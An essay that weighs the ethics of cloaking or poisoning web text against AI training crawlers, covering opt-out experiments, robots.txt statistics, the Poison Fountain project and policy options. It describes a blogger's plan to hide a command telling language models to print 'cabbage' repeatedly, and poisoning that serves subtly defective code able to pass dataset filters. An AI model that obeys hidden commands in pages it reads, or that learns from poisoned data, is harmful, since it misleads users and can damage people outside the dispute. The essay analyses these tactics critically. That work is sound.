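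Defenders of training answer that authors have always let readers learn from their work without asking permission. The Prindle Institute sets out the argument that people may read as much as they like and use what they learn to create new things, and that a model uses text in the same way. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, calls this a freedom to learn and says anyone who can legally access information may analyse and build on it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

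The novelist Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, rejects the comparison with human readers because no human reader could answer requests from a million people at once. Scale does matter in similar cases. A network of cameras that records everyone is different from a neighbour who notices when you leave the house. But scale shows only that training may need its own rules, not that each author should get a veto.

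Philosophers have looked for a difference in kind between a person reading a text and a model training on it. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses two arguments by James McIntyre. In the first, authors have a broad, patent-like right over their work, but a human reader's freedom of thought outweighs it. A model has no such freedom, so the author's right stands. McIntyre doubts that authors have such a broad right and prefers the second argument, which compares a website to an art gallery that may let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photography. Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the gallery, not the artist. Few artists on Instagram can bargain with Meta, which trains its own models on public posts going back to 2007.

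Bozenhard's alternative argument is that people, unlike models, can be held responsible for how they use other people's work. We can blame a plagiarist, for example, or praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer. This difference is real, but it's hard to see how it gives authors a veto. A search index can't be held responsible for anything either, and few people think that indexing a page wrongs its author. The developers who choose the training data can also be held responsible for their choices. Bozenhard replies that this may spread responsibility too widely, and leaves open what property right would follow from the argument.

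Owners who only want to cloak their text may not need to win this dispute, because cloaking can be permissible even if training is too. Nobody has a duty to publish in a form that suits trainers. A poet, for example, may publish in Latin, in shorthand or only at live readings. Owners who want to damage a model do need to show that the trainer has wronged them, because otherwise they are harming someone who did nothing wrong.

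### Can a tiny contribution matter?

A trainer might say that one essay makes no difference to a model, so using it does the author no harm. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing far more text. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which supplied 8% of the tokens in the full dataset. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with those sites and 42.8% without them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, it was 42.6%.

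But if a text adds nothing, the trainer can leave it out without loss. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect robots.txt for roughly this reason.

The experiment also doesn't show that writers as a group contribute little, because a trainer can do without any one text only when there are so many others. Sloan argues that a model's value comes from everyone's writing combined. He guesses that this writing accounts for about 90% of the value, though he would accept an estimate of half.

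Do writers have a right to control the value they contribute? Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft and that, if so, many other AI applications do too. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls it a fallacy to infer a property right from value. For example, a beautiful garden may raise the price of the house next door, but the gardener can't charge the neighbour for the increase.

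Someone can also be wronged without losing anything, as when a person secretly reads your diary and puts it back. That comparison suits a leaked letter better than a blog post, which its author wanted strangers to read. For public text, the claim that training wrongs the author is most convincing when the model competes with the people whose writing it was trained on. Sloan considers training unacceptable if the model is mainly used to crowd out human writing, but acceptable if it brings a great public good, such as cures for many diseases. An owner deciding whether to cloak an essay today can't know which of these effects the next model will have.

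### Are the means harmless?

A font that blocks scrapers may also block a blind person's screen reader. In the ExpShield experiments, unprotected texts became more exposed when most of the dataset carried invisible marks. Owners can limit these harms by choosing a milder tool or offering an accessible copy, but they can't always tell who is affected.

Bailey's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* shows how hard it is, even for a considerate owner, to poison text without affecting innocent readers. After learning that OpenAI had used his writing, Bailey planned to end each post with a hidden command for language models to print "cabbage" one hundred thousand times. He wanted to hide it from screen readers too, so that it would affect only machines. But a chatbot may also find the command when it fetches the page for a human visitor who hasn't taken anything. Bailey also feels guilty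 about the possible environmental harm and isn't sure the idea would work.

### What open learning would lose

When owners withdraw their text, models that help people can't learn from it either. The digital rights group EFF adds that control over training data could let a few companies limit competition, and that established gatekeepers have already used copyright to stifle new tools. The blog Copyhype replies that it's unfair to single out authors, since nobody accuses chip makers or power companies of threatening competition when they charge AI developers.

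The best evidence on who withdraws comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies training data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 websites behind three public training datasets. They measured the share of tokens from sites whose robots.txt files shut out at least one major AI developer or web archive completely:

| Part of the datasets | 2023 | April 2024 |
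|---|---|---|
| All sites | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

The restrictions have continued to spread. In *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, written for Zyte, a company that sells web scraping services, Andrews reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are now closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. This figure isn't directly comparable with the table because it counts sites rather than tokens.

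Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). A developer who obeys these files therefore loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation. A cloak that worked would do much the same to developers who ignore the files.

The measured damage so far is small. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model trained without the refusing sites was somewhat worse at resisting false claims and recalling facts from tables and lists. Removing the news publishers didn't hurt its knowledge of current affairs, probably because other sites republish or repeat the news. The clearest loss was in medicine, where adding the refusing medical sites late in a long training run raised scores on two health-related tests by 1.6 and 2.4 points. After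 a shorter run, one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.4, so the evidence is weak.

These results provide little evidence about small languages, because the models learned from English text, in which thousands of other sites can replace one that leaves. Suppose a language has 50 million words on the web, and one newspaper and one broadcaster wrote 30 million of them. If both cloak their pages, a model loses 60% of the web text in that language. Its speakers would get a worse translator or medical chatbot, while English speakers would hardly notice if two English publishers did the same.

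The same reasoning applies to minority viewpoints, but the people who hold them sometimes want to be left out. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, notes that fan fiction writers have taken down public work and written explicit stories to spoil training data. A developer can't assume that a community benefits when a model learns to imitate it.

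Keeping text from AI developers also harms research and archives. Longpre and colleagues report that more than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl. Yet Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12 sites block Common Crawl's crawler for every one that explicitly allows it, compared with 5 to 1 for OpenAI's training crawler. Owners presumably block the archive because AI developers train on it. An owner who uses robots.txt can at least make an exception for the Internet Archive, but a special font hides the text from every crawler, so a historian searching the archived text would find only codes.

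Still, some owners who can't cloak a page would restrict access to it instead. Longpre and colleagues expect small publishers to leave the open web or move to closed platforms unless they get a better way to control the use of their work. A cloak keeps a page available to most human readers, so it could sometimes leave the public better off than a login wall would.

### Civil disobedience or sabotage?

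Poisoning a text needs a stronger justification than withdrawing it, because withdrawal leaves a model with missing information, while poisoning trains it to produce something false or harmful.

Some supporters see poisoning as a way to bargain. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) described a proposal by Northwestern University researchers that the public use data strikes and data poisoning to gain power over technology companies. Thomson suggests that poisoning may be an innovative response to an intrusion on people's moral rights.

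Others call poisoning civil disobedience. Three Monash University researchers argue in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) that it may be justified if AI companies damage people's rights with the state's approval. They mention Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat under Alabama's segregation laws, and the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system.

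Poisoners would find it hard to meet Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks acted in public, and the police arrested her. Poison, by contrast, works best when the trainer doesn't notice it, and most poisoners are anonymous.

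Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, also doubts that poisoning belongs to this tradition. He argues that isolated attacks change little, and that an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least some of its most critical applications. But wrong answers in those applications do the most harm to people who had no part in the scraping. The article in Stuff concedes that users trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

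Poison Fountain, the project that feeds corrupted data to crawlers, is better described as sabotage. Landymore reports that a member told *The Register* that only weapons are left, and that the project is a weapon. Sabotage can be justified, as when a resistance movement blows up an occupier's railway, but the saboteur needs good reason to think it will reduce the threat. The organisers fear machine intelligence, but a model that writes subtly wrong code isn't obviously less dangerous than one that writes correct code.

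#### A novelist who scrambles a novel

In *Protect Writers*, Hirsch (2026) describes her "war of sabotage", which she began after finding her work in LibGen, a database of pirated books. She considers the font Sans AI the peaceful one of her two weapons.

Suppose a novelist puts a novel online in this font. Despite Hirsch's phrase, this is neither sabotage nor civil disobedience, because the novelist probably breaks no law and a model that can't read the novel doesn't learn from it. Even if the font supplied decoy words instead of codes, the model would only learn some strange sentences from a work of fiction. The font would mostly burden people who use screen readers, and the novelist could offer them an ordinary copy. The plan's main weakness is practical, because a pirated copy in ordinary text would make the font pointless.

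#### A site that serves faulty code

A website can also send crawlers to Poison Fountain's code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the project in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. Of the code samples, 66.5% had defects such as broken logic or misuse of a real programming library. One program was supposed to save a list if there was one, but saved nothing when there was a list.

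The defects are hard to catch. About 93.6% of the code the researchers collected passed the filters used for a public code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. This test assumed that someone had first uploaded the collected code to public repositories, and the researchers didn't train any models on the code. But Common Crawl had already archived ten of the project's code documents.

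Poisoning could harm people who have no part in the dispute. If the poison worked, a programmer at a hospital might ask a model for help and get code that runs but mixes up two patients' appointments. Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool that puts poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, where a person could copy the code without using AI.

The poison can also affect trainers who have done nothing wrong. When a crawler requests the robots.txt file from Poison Fountain's server, the server returns more generated content, so a crawler that would have obeyed a request to stay away never receives one. The poison can end up in a university's open model even if the developers respected every signal they found.

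For these reasons, serving faulty code to crawlers is hard to justify, even for an owner with a real grievance. Publishing false drug doses would be worse. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which tested whether AI systems for scientific research would use poisoned datasets, kept the datasets off the public internet on the grounds that any other way of testing would be unethical. An owner who wants to waste an abusive crawler's time can instead serve obvious gibberish, or true but irrelevant text, on pages that robots.txt clearly forbids.

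Most people who act against AI don't poison data. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 anti-AI actions in posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. More than half targeted crawling or training data, mainly through changes that protect pictures.

### Who gets protection, and who trusts it too much?

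Keeping crawlers out is harder for a retired teacher with a blog, who has to learn how, than for a national newspaper, which can pay someone to do it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, lists thirteen recommended techniques for opting out of data mining. Website owners also make mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked Anthropic crawler names that the company doesn't recognise, but not its actual crawler.

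Small sites also have more to lose. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of the crawler requests classified in one count came from bots that collect pages for several purposes. A site that blocks training may therefore also disappear from search results. A famous newspaper can survive that because readers come to it directly.

The harm from cloaking text falls mainly on people who had no say in it. Cloaking an article takes its owner a few minutes but may leave a blind reader unable to read it. Cloaking a poem does much less harm than cloaking a council's flood warnings, so a public body should almost never use a cloaking font.

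A protection tool could do more harm than having no tool if it gives people false assurance. Suppose 100 people would publish an account of their illness without protection, and half of these accounts would end up in a model that can repeat them. A new tool lowers the risk to 30%, but it persuades another 100 people to publish. With 200 accounts published, the number exposed rises from 50 to 60, even though the tool works as advertised.

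The people most likely to rely on such a tool have the most to lose. A woman who writes about an abusive partner may think an invisible mark keeps her story private, but anyone can still read it, and so can a chatbot with web search. If the protection fails next year, she can't remove her story from a model that has already learned it. Owners should therefore cloak only text they would be willing to publish uncloaked.

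Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) points out that copies of a text remain elsewhere, so even a signal that crawlers obey can give its owner false comfort. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2025), a philosophy blog, thinks refusing consent would be mainly "a psychological victory". That may be reason enough to refuse for a novelist who objects to AI on principle, but not for someone who needs to keep information secret.

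### What could governments do instead?

Governments could leave owners to protect their own text. This self-help needs no new legislation, and Bailey supports it because he thinks the law has failed. But it favours owners with skill and money and burdens disabled readers. Perault, on the other side of the debate, lists technical barriers among the threats to the freedom to learn.

#### Binding signals

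A law could require trainers everywhere to obey a standard refusal. Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers could do this with little loss of general ability. Many authors want to go further and make refusal the default. Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026) reports that 36 groups launched an Australian petition, *Not AI's to Take*, to demand permission and payment before any training.

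Noble warns that if websites can identify every bot with certainty, they can admit only approved ones and block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. A site's signals also don't cover copies on other sites, and Mantia notes that the people who post those copies can't consent for the author. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that refused, the share of documents containing a long passage that also appears on the New York Times site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished those passages.

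#### Disclosure and audits

An owner can't enforce a refusal without knowing what a company trained on. Researchers who work on data watermarks have suggested letting auditors check for marked documents, and authors who want payment would need similar evidence. Developers have strong reasons to keep their sources secret, and a full public list would also show poisoners which sites get past the filters. A confidential audit would keep that list from poisoners, but the public would have to trust the auditor. Disclosure doesn't give owners a right to refuse or be paid, but it probably has to come first because both rights are hard to enforce without it.

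#### Collective payment

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training on their work. Other scholars prefer levies or compulsory licences, under which developers may use everything but must pay into a fund. A fund fits Sloan's point that the value comes from everyone's writing together, and nobody would need to negotiate millions of separate contracts.

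The individual payments might disappoint people, however. Suppose developers paid in $1 billion a year, and the fund divided it equally over the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training mix:

| Contributor | Tokens | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| An essayist with one essay | 2,000 | 34 cents |
| A novelist with one novel | 130,000 | $22 |
| A newspaper with two million articles | 2 billion | $337,000 |

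Sending the essayist 34 cents could cost more than 34 cents. *The AI Copyright Trap* warns that stronger copyright may satisfy a small group of powerful stakeholders and harm more vulnerable creators. A fund that pays by volume would have a similar bias, but the fund could instead support libraries, local news or writing in languages with few speakers. No payment would satisfy an author who objects to any training on their work, and a compulsory licence would take away that author's right to refuse.

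#### Standards for protection tools

A standards body could test cloaks and similar tools, as other bodies test bicycle locks, and publish the results on a label. The label would list which models the testers used, how much protection remained after a simple clean-up or a screenshot, and whether a blind reader could still use the page. The strongest reason for such testing is that owners might otherwise believe an advertisement and publish something private.

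Testing would be expensive for volunteers who give their tools away, and a public test would show trainers how to defeat the tools. A result could be out of date within months, as happened with tools against facial recognition, so each label would need an expiry date. Owners would also have to understand that their text stays online after the label expires.
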